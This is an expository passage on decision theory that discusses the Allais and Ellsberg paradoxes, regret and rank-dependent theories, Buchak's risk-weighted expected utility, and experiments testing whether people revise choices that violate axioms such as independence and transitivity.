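With σ = 0.7 and u(x) = x^0.8, values that Echenique and Tserenjigmid use in a simulation, cutting a probability from 100% to 80% lowers its weight from 1 to 0.68, a loss of about a third. Cutting it from 25% to 20% lowers the weight from 0.293 to 0.256, a loss of about an eighth. If 3,000 has a utility of 1, then 4,000 has a utility of 1.26. A person with these parameters therefore prefers a sure 3,000 (valued at 1) to an 80% chance of 4,000 (0.85), but prefers a 20% chance of 4,000 (0.32) to a 25% chance of 3,000 (0.29).

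### Regret

Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's regret theory, also from 1982, leaves the probabilities alone. A person compares what she gets with what the other option would have given her, and large differences count more than in proportion. Suppose that nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.2, and that she squares each difference:

- **A against B.** A is better by 1 with a 1% chance, which counts for 0.01. B is better by 0.2 with a 10% chance, which counts for 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.004. She takes A.
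- **C against D, drawn separately.** C wins when D loses with a probability of 0.11 × 0.90, which counts for 0.099. D wins when C loses with a probability of 0.89 × 0.10, and the difference is then 1.2, so this counts for 0.089 × 1.44 = 0.128. She takes D.

If one ticket settles both lotteries, as in the table, she compares C and D just as she compares A and B, so she takes C. Regret theory therefore predicts that the pattern depends on how the draws are linked, which experiments can test. Rank-dependent utility makes no such prediction, because it uses only each option's own probabilities.

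Regret might also justify the choice. Under Broome's rule for redescribing outcomes, "nothing, after turning down a certain million" may count as a different outcome from "nothing" if it is rational to care about the difference. This defence covers only people who would feel regret and who think it is worth avoiding. Regret theory also permits circular preferences, so people who follow it may be vulnerable to a money pump.

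### Savage's correction

People's choices of A and D are not enough to refute independence as a standard. Ahmed notes in the book review *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that a mismatch between the theory and what people do "may be neither here nor there" from a normative perspective.

Leonard Savage, who chose A and D when he first saw the problem, made the most famous attempt to show that this choice is a mistake. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he describes how he changed his mind by setting out the hundred tickets, with prizes of $500,000 and $2.5 million. If a ticket between 12 and 100 came up, his choice would make no difference. On the other eleven tickets, both problems gave him the same choice between a sure $500,000 and a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million. He preferred the sure $500,000, so he kept A, switched from D to C, and wrote that he had corrected an error.

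By the reflective test, Savage's first answer was irrational for him. But his reason for ignoring tickets 12 to 100 is a more vivid form of the independence axiom, and someone can understand the table and still think those tickets matter, perhaps because they make the million certain in the first problem. The table also doesn't show which choice to change, since switching from A to B would remove the conflict just as well. The next section covers how people reacted when experimenters showed them arguments like Savage's.

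### Deciding in stages

Another argument for independence divides the first problem into two stages. The chooser has an 89% chance of receiving $1 million immediately, which ends the game. Otherwise, she must choose between $1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Planning to take the million is equivalent to choosing A, and planning to gamble is equivalent to choosing B.

Before the draw, the person who squares probabilities values A at 1 and B at 0.9925, so she plans to take the million. If she reaches the second stage, however, the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2.236 = 1.85 to her and the million is worth 1, so she will gamble. If she foresees this, she will pay up to $15,000 to have the second choice removed, because B is worth as much to her as a sure $985,000. If she pays $10,000, she ends up with $990,000 for certain, when she could have had $1 million for certain by taking the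 money at the second stage. An expected utility maximiser never pays such a fee, because her preference at the second stage agrees with her plan.

In decision theory, a sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices and plans around them. A resolute chooser sticks to her original plan, so she pays nothing, but at the second stage she has to turn down a gamble that she would accept if someone offered it to her on its own. The economist Mark Machina defended this behaviour in 1989, arguing that the risks a person has already run can still matter to her, much as an earlier meal affects which one she wants next. A defender of independence will reply that the 89% branch can no longer happen.

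The argument therefore adds the possibility of a sure loss to Savage's reasoning, but only for someone who cannot or will not stick to her plan.

### Buchak's defence

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that choosing A and D can be fully rational. In her 2013 book, *Risk and Rationality*, she rejects the two usual ways of defending expected utility, calling the choice irrational and redescribing the outcomes. Her alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, has the same form as the rank-dependent formula, but it uses the person's own degrees of belief instead of given probabilities and a risk function, r, instead of w. She differs from Quiggin mainly in offering it as a standard of rational choice.

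Buchak explains in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that three attitudes determine a person's preferences: how much she wants each outcome, how likely she thinks it is, and how much weight she gives to worse outcomes relative to better ones. Expected utility theory fixes the third for everyone. Buchak thinks people may differ on it, just as they may differ in what they want. If that is right, a person who chooses A and D can defend her choices by saying that she gives the worst possible outcome more weight than its probability alone would.

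Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, replied that such a person does maximise expected utility if we treat the option that produced an outcome as part of that outcome. Suppose an option offers utilities of 3, 5 and 6 with chances of 30%, 30% and 40%. With r(p) = p², its risk-weighted value is 4.14. Ordinary expected utility gives the same value if we replace the three utilities with 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4. Buchak objects that the best outcome then has the lowest number. If we first subtract 3 from all the original utilities, which changes nothing because the zero point is arbitrary, the replacement numbers become 0, 2.2 and 1.2, and the worst outcome has the lowest number instead. She concludes that these numbers do not reflect how the person ranks anything.

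Pettigrew also argued that expected utility gives better estimates of what options turn out to be worth. Suppose one bet yields 100 units of utility if a fair coin lands heads, and another yields 100 if it lands tails. Expected utility values each bet at 50, while a person who squares probabilities values each at 25. However the coin lands, one bet turns out to be worth 100 and the other 0. The expected utility estimates are each off by 50, while hers are off by 75 and 25. The squared errors add up to 5,000 for expected utility and 6,250 for her, so her estimates are worse either way.

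Buchak answers that this is a fault in a set of estimates and does not show that the person will ever choose an option that leaves her worse off whatever happens. The result also depends on squaring the errors, which penalises large errors disproportionately. Without squaring, the errors add up to 100 for both.

Other objections concern the drawbacks of living by the theory. Rachael Briggs argues that sophisticated choice cannot vindicate people who follow the theory, while Buchak thinks both sophisticated and resolute choice can. Briggs adds that these people cannot break a decision into parts and settle each part for good, because the value of a part depends on the rest of the option. Buchak accepts that the theory has real drawbacks of this kind, but thinks people who follow it can still simplify their decisions in natural ways.

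Thoma and Weisberg (2019) raise a different problem in *No escape from Allais*. A person who wins $1 million may still fall ill or invest badly. Thoma and Weisberg argue that Buchak's theory applies only when the description of each outcome includes everything that matters, and that under such a description it struggles to recommend A and D, because A no longer guarantees a single outcome. Buchak has offered two replies, and they find faults in both. If they are right, her theory may still be a defensible view of risk, but it loses the example that most supported it.

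### Allais's own standard

According to Mongin, Allais wanted to know whether "the rational man" could choose A and D, and did not intend the example as evidence about ordinary behaviour. He thought careful experiments could help answer the question, and called this idea "the experimental definition of rationality".

Mongin develops Allais's method into a proposal that experiments record people's considered judgments as well as their choices. Researchers should use the judgments to identify rational subjects, and then see which rules these subjects endorse. Their endorsement gives a rule some normative support. Allais's method would provide evidence about the rule itself, whereas the reflective test shows only whether a choice is rational for the person who made it.

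The experiment's result depends heavily on how researchers pick the rational subjects. If they require subjects to respect independence, the experiment cannot support A and D. If they don't, a defender of the axiom will say that they have included people who make mistakes. Both sides might accept selecting people who understand probability and can correctly state the consequences of each option, but these people might still disagree with one another, and then the experiment would not settle the matter.

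### How often the pattern appears

Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, re-analysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". The usual pattern appeared in 38 experiments, the reverse pattern in 16, and neither in 27. The paradox was more likely when the prizes were large and imaginary, when the middle prize was close to the top one, and when experimenters stated plain probabilities instead of describing a lottery in stages. It tended to reverse when the risky option split its probability equally between the best and worst outcomes.

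The same economists also re-analysed 143 designs of the common ratio problem, with 14,909 participants. The usual effect appeared in 85 designs and the reverse in 15. Larger real payments made the usual effect rarer, while larger imaginary payments made it slightly more common. Allais's original example, with millions at stake and no money changing hands, is therefore close to the most favourable setting for finding the effect.

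Repeating the gamble also weakens the effect. Over many plays, a gamble's average payoff is close to its expected value, so there is less reason to accept a lower expected value in exchange for certainty. In *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions*, DeKay, Schley and colleagues report seven studies with 2,391 participants, in which common-ratio effects shrank but did not disappear when people would play their chosen gamble repeatedly.

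### Choices against valuations

These counts mostly come from choices, and random error can produce a common ratio effect in people who maximise expected utility. *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* therefore used pairs of valuations instead. In Kahneman and Tversky's problem, for example, a participant would state the sure amount that is as good as an 80% chance of 4,000, and the amount for which a 25% chance of winning is as good as a 20% chance of 4,000. Under expected utility, the two amounts are the same. McGranaghan, Nielsen and their co-authors found no systematic difference between them among 900 online participants.

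Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that valuations can mislead as well. For the woman whose utility is the square root of money, a 90% chance of $25 has an expected utility of 4.5. If she misjudges this by 1 in either direction, she values the gamble at a certain $12.25 or $30.25, which average $21.25. Dividing both winning probabilities by four means she must instead state the prize that would make a 25% chance of winning it as good as a 22.5% chance of $25. The same error now counts four times as much when she converts it into money, so she states $0.25 or $72.25, which average $36.25. Her average valuations differ even though she maximises expected utility apart from the errors.

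Comparing how often one valuation exceeds the other avoids this problem only if the errors are symmetric in a particular way. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that with other errors, an expected utility maximiser could produce almost any result. In the example, the bias creates the effect, so this doesn't show that bias hid a real effect among the 900 participants. The economists Shubatt and Yang suggest that valuations could have hidden it through noise that compresses the amounts people state.

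Echenique and Tserenjigmid's stricter test for choices requires a majority to switch sides. By that test, 41% of the 143 earlier designs show the common ratio effect and 7% show the reverse. For the choices made by the 900 participants, the figures are 10% and 10%. Part of the gap comes from the lotteries used. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a person who follows prospect theory exactly and gave her 3,645 versions of the problem. She switched sides in only 383, and in all of those the sure amount was within 20% of the gamble's average payoff. Earlier experiments mostly used such versions.

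In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues use response times to separate preference from error. People take longer and make more errors when two options are almost equally good. The researchers had 115 students in Zurich make each choice eleven times. If, for every possible time limit, a student chose one option within that limit at least as often as the other, then any model in a very broad class that fits her data must give that option the higher utility, whatever the shape of the errors. About nine in ten cases met this condition.

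In the three common ratio problems, 52% to 65% of the students whose preferences the method could identify preferred the riskier option when neither option was certain, but only 9% to 14% did when the safer option was certain. The common consequence effect was smaller and appeared in two of three problems. Random error cannot explain the large gaps in the common ratio problems, though the lotteries were again close to the classic ones.

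Whether people seem more averse to risk in choices or in valuations may also depend on the problem. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using 424 experiments in which the same people did both. People appeared more averse to risk in choices when a sure amount was set against a lottery with two outcomes, and more averse in valuations when the lottery had three. The common ratio problem has a two-outcome lottery and Allais's has a three-outcome one. If the finding holds, choices will tend to enlarge the common ratio effect and valuations the common consequence effect.

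### Away from the classic numbers

Rank-dependent utility and prospect theory, with the parameters theorists usually give them, predict that the common ratio and common consequence effects both hold whatever the probabilities. Experimenters had rarely tested this prediction. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) report that 34 of 81 common consequence experiments used Allais's own probabilities. In those 34, the usual pattern of choices was 17 percentage points more common than the reverse. In the other 47, the reverse was 3 points more common.

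Their own experiment gave 2,102 participants problems covering 20 combinations of probabilities. In one combination the options were:

- $27 for certain;
- a 90% chance of $35;
- a 9% chance of $35 and a 90% chance of $27;
- a 10% chance of $27;
- a 9% chance of $35.

The third option mixes the first two, giving a 90% chance of the sure $27 and a 10% chance of the gamble. Under independence, the mixture's value lies between theirs. Comparing the sure amount with the plain gamble, and then the last two options with each other, gives a common ratio problem. Replacing the plain gamble with the mixture gives a common consequence problem. One experiment can therefore measure both effects and people's preference for mixtures.

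The common ratio and common consequence effects both appeared near the classic probabilities. The common ratio effect weakened as the scaling factor rose and disappeared when the second pair kept half or more of the original chances. The common consequence effect reversed when the gamble's chance of winning was low. Across much of the range, people liked mixtures and showed a modest common ratio effect and a strong reverse common consequence effect. None of the leading alternatives to expected utility, including the usual versions of prospect theory, allows this combination. Individuals varied widely, and the most common combination accounted for only 15% of observations. Choices and valuations showed the same overall pattern.

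McGranaghan and colleagues propose that people value a lottery's "upside potential", weighing the total chance of winning something against the average size of the prize if they win. The mixture in the example keeps a 99% chance of winning and adds some chance of $35, which would make it attractive. The model accounts for the combination of effects, as well as people's liking for long shots and their caution about likely gains. But the researchers built it after seeing these results, and it has not yet been tested independently on other kinds of lottery.

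## Experiments that let people revise choices that break an axiom

Savage changed one of his answers to Allais's problem after he set out the hundred tickets in a table. Researchers have since tested whether other people would do the same. They give people problems in which people tend to break an axiom, show them the conflict and let them choose again. These experiments come close to the reflective test, under which a choice is rational for a person if she does not wish to change it after seeing an analysis of it.

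### Arguing with subjects

In an experiment reported in 1968, the decision theorist Kenneth MacCrimmon gave business executives choices designed to lead them to break five principles of decision theory. The executives read arguments for and against the principles, then discussed them with MacCrimmon for about half an hour. Most of their choices agreed with the principles either from the start or after the discussion. But *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) recounts that later researchers worried that an experimenter in a free discussion may steer people without meaning to.

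Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether written arguments would change people's choices. In their 1974 experiment, 29 subjects answered a version of Allais's problem. Those who had broken the independence axiom then read an argument for it, and those who had obeyed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. When they chose again, Allais's pattern, which breaks the axiom, was still the most common. In another experiment, subjects read both arguments before choosing and rated the one against independence as more convincing, yet most of them obeyed the axiom in Allais's problem.

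These choices were hypothetical and the sample was very small. Economists at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the first experiment with 147 subjects and paid each one the outcome of a randomly drawn choice in real money. Before reading anything, 60 subjects broke independence, split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and its reverse. After reading, 61 broke it, 50 with Allais's pattern and 11 with the reverse.

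Of the 60 subjects who read Savage's argument, 32 switched to respecting the axiom. Of the 87 who read Allais's argument, 31 switched to his pattern. More people still chose Allais's pattern at the end than at the start, because half of the 32 who switched after reading Savage's argument had begun with the reverse pattern, which nobody had defended to them. By the reflective test, the 31 people whom Allais's argument persuaded had been mistaken to obey the axiom.

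That verdict assumes that the arguments caused the switches. Every subject read an argument, so we can't tell how many would have switched through random error alone. Some may also have switched to please the experimenter. A related experiment makes that explanation somewhat less likely, since subjects who read both arguments switched about as often as those who read only the opposing one.

### Endorsing an axiom before breaking it

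Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people what they thought of the axioms before they had broken any, to keep the experimenter's authority from swaying them. The experiment had three stages and 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

First, each subject saw a series of rules, illustrated with coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries with prizes of up to $30. For each rule, she decided whether the rule would determine her choice or she would choose for herself. If she accepted transitivity and the experimenters later drew that decision for payment, they would ask her to choose between A and B and between B and C. If she chose A and then B, they would give her A rather than C without asking. Accepting a rule she disagreed with could therefore leave her with a lottery she didn't want.

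Six of the rules were axioms. Transitivity, dominance and the independence axiom are familiar from earlier sections. The others were:

- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Someone who picks A from A, B and C also picks A when only A and B are on offer.
- **Branch independence.** If two lotteries share a part, replacing that part with something else in both leaves the preference unchanged. Choosing A and D in Allais's problem breaks this rule.
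- **Consistency.** Someone who picks A over B once will pick A over B again.

Another six were "control" axioms, which reversed the originals. Reversed transitivity, for example, gave C rather than A to a subject who preferred A to B and B to C. Nielsen and Rehbeck used these to measure how many people would accept any rule they were shown, whether to please the experimenter or to save effort. Six more rules were meaningless and made it harder to spot the pairs of original and reversed axioms.

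Around 85% of subjects accepted each axiom, from 82% for branch independence to 90% for dominance. On average, about 11% accepted a control axiom.

Subjects then made 33 choices among lotteries. Nielsen and Rehbeck had taken these choices from earlier studies because people often broke the axioms in them. Wanting to follow an axiom did not make subjects more likely to follow it. Those who had accepted an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had declined it, a difference that could be due to chance.

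Finally, each subject saw every conflict between a rule she had accepted and her own choices. She might, for instance, have taken a 20% chance of $10 when the alternatives were a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7, then switched to the 40% chance of $6 when the $7 lottery was removed. This is the decoy effect, which a later section covers. The screen showed the rule beside her choices, with an explanation of which choices followed from the rule. She could change her lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was, and any of these decisions might count for payment.

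There were 468 conflicts with the six axioms. Subjects changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom in 47% of them and gave up the axiom in 13%. In 37% they changed neither, and in 3% they changed both or made a change that still broke the axiom. When the conflict was with a control axiom, they gave up the axiom more often (35%) than they changed their lottery choices to fit it (20%).

By the reflective test, the 47% were mistakes and the 13% were rational. The 37% are harder to classify. A subject who leaves a conflict unresolved does not want to change her choice, so it seems rational by the test, but she has also said that she wants all such choices to follow the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that many of these subjects were tired. In a version where declining a rule cost $1, people accepted more rules and so faced more conflicts. They left 33% of the first conflicts unresolved and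 65% of the last. Gilboa and two co-authors have defended another possibility, that a person can reasonably keep a principle while making an exception to it.

### Which axioms people revise toward

The average is 47%, but the axioms differ widely. The last column of the table gives the share of conflicts with the reversed axiom that subjects resolved by changing their lottery choices to fit it.

| Axiom | Conflicts | Changed lottery choice | Gave up axiom | Left conflict standing | Changed lottery choice to fit reversed axiom |
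|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | 43% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 14% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 0% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% | 25% |
| Independence axiom | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 24% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% | 44% |

If people prefer an axiom for good reasons, they should change their choices to fit it far more often than to fit its opposite. Subjects clearly did so for transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, but not for dominance, although more of them had accepted it than any other axiom. The last column rests on few cases, only seven for consistency, so we can conclude little from the smaller gaps.

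Whether people violate dominance also depends heavily on the lotteries used. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's problems, the better option was hard to spot. One problem offered a choice between a lottery with an 85% chance of $19, a 5% chance of $16 and a 10% chance of $2, and a lottery with a 90% chance of $19, a 5% chance of $3 and a 5% chance of $2. The second lottery dominates, but a person who compares the two line by line sees $16 against $3 and may pick the first.

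Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter online experiment on the independence axiom alone, with 500 participants. Three quarters accepted the axiom and one quarter accepted its opposite. Participants who broke the axiom changed their lottery choices to fit it in 31% of conflicts. Those who had accepted the opposite rule changed their choices to fit that rule at the same rate. Some of the revisions toward independence may therefore show only that people will follow a rule they are shown.

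Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, in *Reconsidering mistakes*, re-analysed the original data in 2026 and repeated the experiment for independence of irrelevant alternatives with 451 new subjects. They confirmed that people say they want to follow the standard axioms, but found evidence that people regard their violations as mistakes for only two of them, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The new subjects were tested only on the second, so the finding on transitivity presumably rests on the original 41 conflicts.

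People may fail to recognise a violation of a more demanding axiom even when someone points it out. Similarly, Nielsen and Rehbeck observed that subjects were least likely to resolve conflicts with the three axioms that involve mixing lotteries. A high rate of unrevised choices for the harder axioms could therefore mean that people reject the axiom or that they do not understand it, and both groups count as rational under the reflective test.

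The online experiment gives a hint about which is more likely. Participants also took a cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Those with below-average scores changed their lottery choices to fit independence in 36% of conflicts and gave up the axiom in 17%. Those with above-average scores did each about equally often (27% and 30%). People who gave up the axiom also took longer before their first click, 41 seconds compared with 28. These are only correlations, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if thinking harder always led people to accept independence. Some participants may have used the rule to settle choices they found difficult. One wrote that the inconsistent choices were "the ones that troubled me most".

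### When most violations look intentional

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) changed several features of this design in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Their main experiment, in Bonn, had 237 subjects and covered dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence. They left out the control axioms and called the rules "choice assistants", partly because they feared that German students would feel obliged to obey a rule. Every subject reviewed all her choices, including those that broke no axiom, and saw the choices related to each axiom together.

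They also chose lotteries that give a person a reason to break the axiom. In one problem, a draw from 100 numbers settled both options:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Option 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both options give a 20% chance of €30, but option 1 gives a 42% chance of €9 and option 2 only a 38% chance, so option 1 dominates. Regret theory can still favour option 2, because a person who takes option 1 may get nothing when option 2 would have given her €30. If she values money at its face amount, squares each difference in payoff and weights it by its probability, the cases where option 1 does better add up to about 0.20 × 21² + 0.42 × 9² = 122, and those where option 2 does better add up to about 0.18 × 9² + 0.20 × 30² = 195.

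Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the subject ended up accepting the axiom and changing her choices to fit it, and intentional if she ended up declining the axiom and still breaking it. Neither label depended on whether she had accepted the axiom at the beginning. The 237 subjects and four axioms gave 948 records. In 59% of them the subject never broke the axiom, and another 16% fitted neither description. Of the remaining quarter, about 70% were intentional violations and 30% were mistakes.

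When people are counted instead of records, 26 subjects never broke an axiom, 26 broke at least one and always revised their choices to comply, and 55 broke at least one and always kept their choices. The other 130 had mixed or unclear records, so the finding that about half of the subjects reject the axioms applies only to the 107 who could be classified.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from whose violations they count. Nielsen and Rehbeck let people revise their lottery choices only if they had accepted the axiom. This excludes people who had not accepted an axiom, broke it and would have stood by their choice. Herweg and colleagues included these people, then repeated the analysis without them. The table shows how often people gave up the axiom, as a share of the cases in which they gave up either the axiom or the lottery choice. Herweg and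 colleagues' figures count a subject's whole record on an axiom as one case, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck's count each violation separately.

| Axiom | Nielsen and Rehbeck | Herweg and colleagues, only people who first accepted the axiom | Herweg and colleagues, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 42% | 13% | 45% |
| Transitivity | 7% | 43% | 73% |
| Consistency | 0% | 45% | 75% |
| Branch independence | 0% | 63% | 91% |

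Leaving out people who had declined the axiom lowers each of Herweg and colleagues' figures by about 30 percentage points. But it isn't clear that these people should count as rejecting the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that someone who agrees with a rule may still decline to use it, because she expects to follow it anyway or prefers to choose for herself. Herweg and colleagues counted such a person's violation as intentional if she did nothing in the last stage. Subjects had actively dropped an axiom they once accepted in only 29% of the cases counted as intentional.

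The consistency results strengthen this doubt. In an extra version with 112 subjects, Herweg and colleagues listed only each lottery's prizes and probabilities, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done. This made the paired problems that tested consistency identical, so a subject broke the axiom by answering the same question in two different ways. Among the clear cases, 71% still counted as intentional. Some of these subjects may have found the lotteries equally good, so either answer would do, and others may not have bothered to change anything. Neither explanation implies that they reject consistency as a principle.

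The same version tested whether visible regret explains the results. The plain list hides what a person would have won with the other lottery, so regret should have less influence. Yet the share of violations that were intentional remained high, at 83% for transitivity and 87% for branch independence. Only the dominance result changed much. None of the 112 subjects broke dominance, because the plain list made the better option easy to see. The regret that Herweg and colleagues built into their problems may have led people to break dominance, but it does not explain why so many stood by their other violations.

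Even among people who first accepted the axiom, the two experiments' results differ in the same direction for every axiom except dominance. Control axioms are one possible reason, since the standard axioms look good next to plainly absurd rules. Benjamin and his co-authors, in a passage quoted by Herweg and colleagues, argued that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design created pressure to endorse the axioms and none to reject them. The best evidence for an effect of control axioms comes from transitivity, which both teams explained with the same picture. 83% of subjects accepted it when it appeared alongside control axioms, and 68% accepted it without them. But the teams also differed in language, in whether they used the word "rule" and in whether subjects revised their choices one at a time, so nobody can yet say how much the control axioms contributed.

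For Allais's problem, branch independence is the axiom that matters most. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects never gave it up, but that result comes from one problem and 22 violations. Only 40% of Herweg and colleagues' subjects accepted it to begin with, and most who clearly broke it stood by their choices. The Osnabrück result falls in between, as roughly half of the people who read Savage's argument changed their minds. The reflective test therefore does not settle whether Allais's pattern is a mistake. It seems to be one for some people, and how many depends on how the experimenter presents the axiom.

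### Showing people the same choice twice

Another approach is to show people a contradiction without stating an axiom. Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 students at Cornell University to make hypothetical retirement investments. At 35, they would choose between a safe plan and a risky one. If they took the risky plan, the market would do well or badly with equal chances, and at 50 they would choose again between safe and risky options. The researchers presented these choices in seven formats. The format should make no difference to someone who follows expected utility theory. One format showed a gamble in two stages, for example, and another combined the stages into a single lottery by multiplying the probabilities. Students contradicted themselves between these two formats 26% of the time.

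When two answers conflicted, the student saw both on one screen and said whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. She could then change either answer, both or neither. This is close to Gilboa's version of the reflective test, because she received no new facts or expert arguments.

The researchers followed 237 students who returned two to four weeks later for another session. By the end, the students' answers contained 8% of the possible contradictions between formats, down from 22%, and 5% of the possible circular preferences, down from 38%. Students gave the same answers in both sessions 68% of the time before revising and 72% afterwards. This slight increase suggests that they were not just removing inconsistencies at random.

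The researchers checked whether students felt pressure to revise by also asking them to reconsider answers that agreed. Students changed these only 2% of the time, compared with 46% when their answers conflicted. The check isn't perfect, because students with conflicting answers read that they had chosen one way "but in another question" the other way, and this wording may suggest that something was wrong. When students explained their revisions, 46% said they had made a mistake at first, and 38% said answering the questions had changed what they wanted.

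These findings support the view that many violations are mistakes, but they cover a limited range. Benjamin and colleagues used only probabilities of 25% and 50% in their risky prospects, so they did not test the small differences near certainty that matter in Allais's problem. Students also made one kind of contradiction as often at the end as at the beginning, 14% of the time. They chose differently at 50 depending on whether they had earlier turned down the safe plan themselves or had been placed on the risky path.

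A defender of Allais's pattern could welcome this result, because the multi-stage argument for independence assumes that options no longer available should not affect a person's next choice. Benjamin and colleagues tested whether people were comparing their prospects with the safe plan they had given up, which in the researchers' model would make them bolder. About as many students became more cautious as became bolder. To explain these choices, a theory would have to allow the same lost option to make some people bolder and others more cautious.

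## The Ellsberg paradox: avoiding unknown probabilities

The lotteries in Allais's problem have known probabilities, but most decisions outside a laboratory do not, so a theory of choice needs another source for them. Savage showed that a person who satisfies his axioms acts as if she assigned her own probability to every event and used those probabilities to maximise expected utility. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described simple bets in which many people's choices are inconsistent with any such probabilities.

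An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The chooser will draw one ball, and each bet pays $10 or nothing:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $10 | nothing | nothing |
| Black | nothing | $10 | nothing |
| Red or yellow | $10 | nothing | $10 |
| Black or yellow | nothing | $10 | $10 |

Offered the first two bets, many people take red. Offered the last two, the same people take "black or yellow". Both times they choose the bet with a known chance of winning, which is 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "black or yellow". Let r, b and y be a person's probabilities for the three colours:

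1. Preferring red to black means r > b.
2. Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" means b + y > r + y.
3. Subtracting y from both sides of line 2 leaves b > r, which contradicts line 1.

Changing the utility of money does not explain the Ellsberg choices, because every bet has the same two outcomes. Rank-dependent utility does not explain them either. It gives more weight to a higher probability, so the person would still choose whichever bet she thought more likely to win.

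Economists call uncertainty without known probabilities "ambiguity" and the preference for known probabilities "ambiguity aversion". The choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, his version of the independence axiom for events without stated probabilities. In each choice, the two bets pay the same if the ball is yellow, so under the principle that payoff should not affect the decision.

### How common the pattern is

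Oechssler and Roomets (2015) reviewed 39 experiments of this kind and found that, on average, slightly more than half of the subjects were ambiguity averse. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in a survey of the field, describe ambiguity aversion as ubiquitous outside the laboratory too. But in some studies of bets that can only lose money, most people preferred the unknown probabilities.

A subject might avoid black because she suspects that the experimenter has put few black balls in the urn. *Ellsberg Revisited* (Halevy, 2007) removed this reason by letting subjects choose which colour to bet on. One urn held five red and five black balls, and another held ten balls in an unknown mixture. Someone who assigns probabilities to the colours must think that at least one of them has a 50% chance or better in the unknown urn, so she should value a bet on that urn at least as highly as a bet on the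 known one. Yet when the prize was 2 Canadian dollars, the lowest price at which subjects would sell their bet averaged $1.06 for the known urn and $0.88 for the unknown one. When other subjects played for $20, the averages were $8.37 and $6.66.

### The multiple-prior model

In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed that a person may have a whole set of probabilities, C, instead of one. She works out a bet's expected utility under each member of the set and values the bet at the lowest result:

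V(f) = the minimum, over all p in C, of p₁·u(f₁) + p₂·u(f₂) + …

Here f₁, f₂ and so on are what the bet f pays in each possible state of the world. Economists call this rule maxmin expected utility, because the person picks the option with the highest minimum. Suppose she allows every mixture of black and yellow, and set the utility of $10 at 1 and of nothing at 0:

| Bet | Chance of winning across the set | Value |
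|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

She makes both of Ellsberg's choices, and she would still make them with a narrower set. For example, if she thinks the urn holds between 20 and 40 black balls, black is worth 2/9 and "red or yellow" is worth 5/9.

The model also restricts her other choices. It predicts that she will avoid unknown probabilities when she can only lose, but those studies of losses found the opposite. It also predicts that she will like hedges, as the woman with the rain tickets did. Bets on black and on yellow are each worth 0 to her under the widest set, but if a coin toss decides which of the two colors pays, she wins with a probability of exactly 1/3 whatever the mix of black and yellow in the urn.

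The decision theorist Howard Raiffa turned this into an objection in 1961. If the bettor may choose her colour, she can toss the coin herself to pick between the two colours whose numbers are unknown, which gives her the same 1/3 chance of winning as a bet on red. A defender can reply that once the coin lands, the bettor has a bet on one colour, and its chance of winning is still unknown.

### From what she can prove to what she chooses

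The 2010 paper by Gilboa and colleagues that distinguished objective from subjective rationality also derives the maxmin rule from a more cautious starting point, an incomplete preference that contains only the rankings the chooser could prove to others. One bet is objectively at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability in the set. For example, "black or yellow" is objectively better than red because its chance of winning is 2/3 and red's is 1/3. Red and black have no objective ranking, because the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3.

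She still has to choose, so she needs a second, complete preference. Two conditions connect it to the first:

- **Consistency.** If she can prove that one bet is at least as good as another, her complete preference agrees.
- **Caution.** If she cannot prove that an uncertain bet is at least as good as one with known chances, she finds the one with known chances at least as good.

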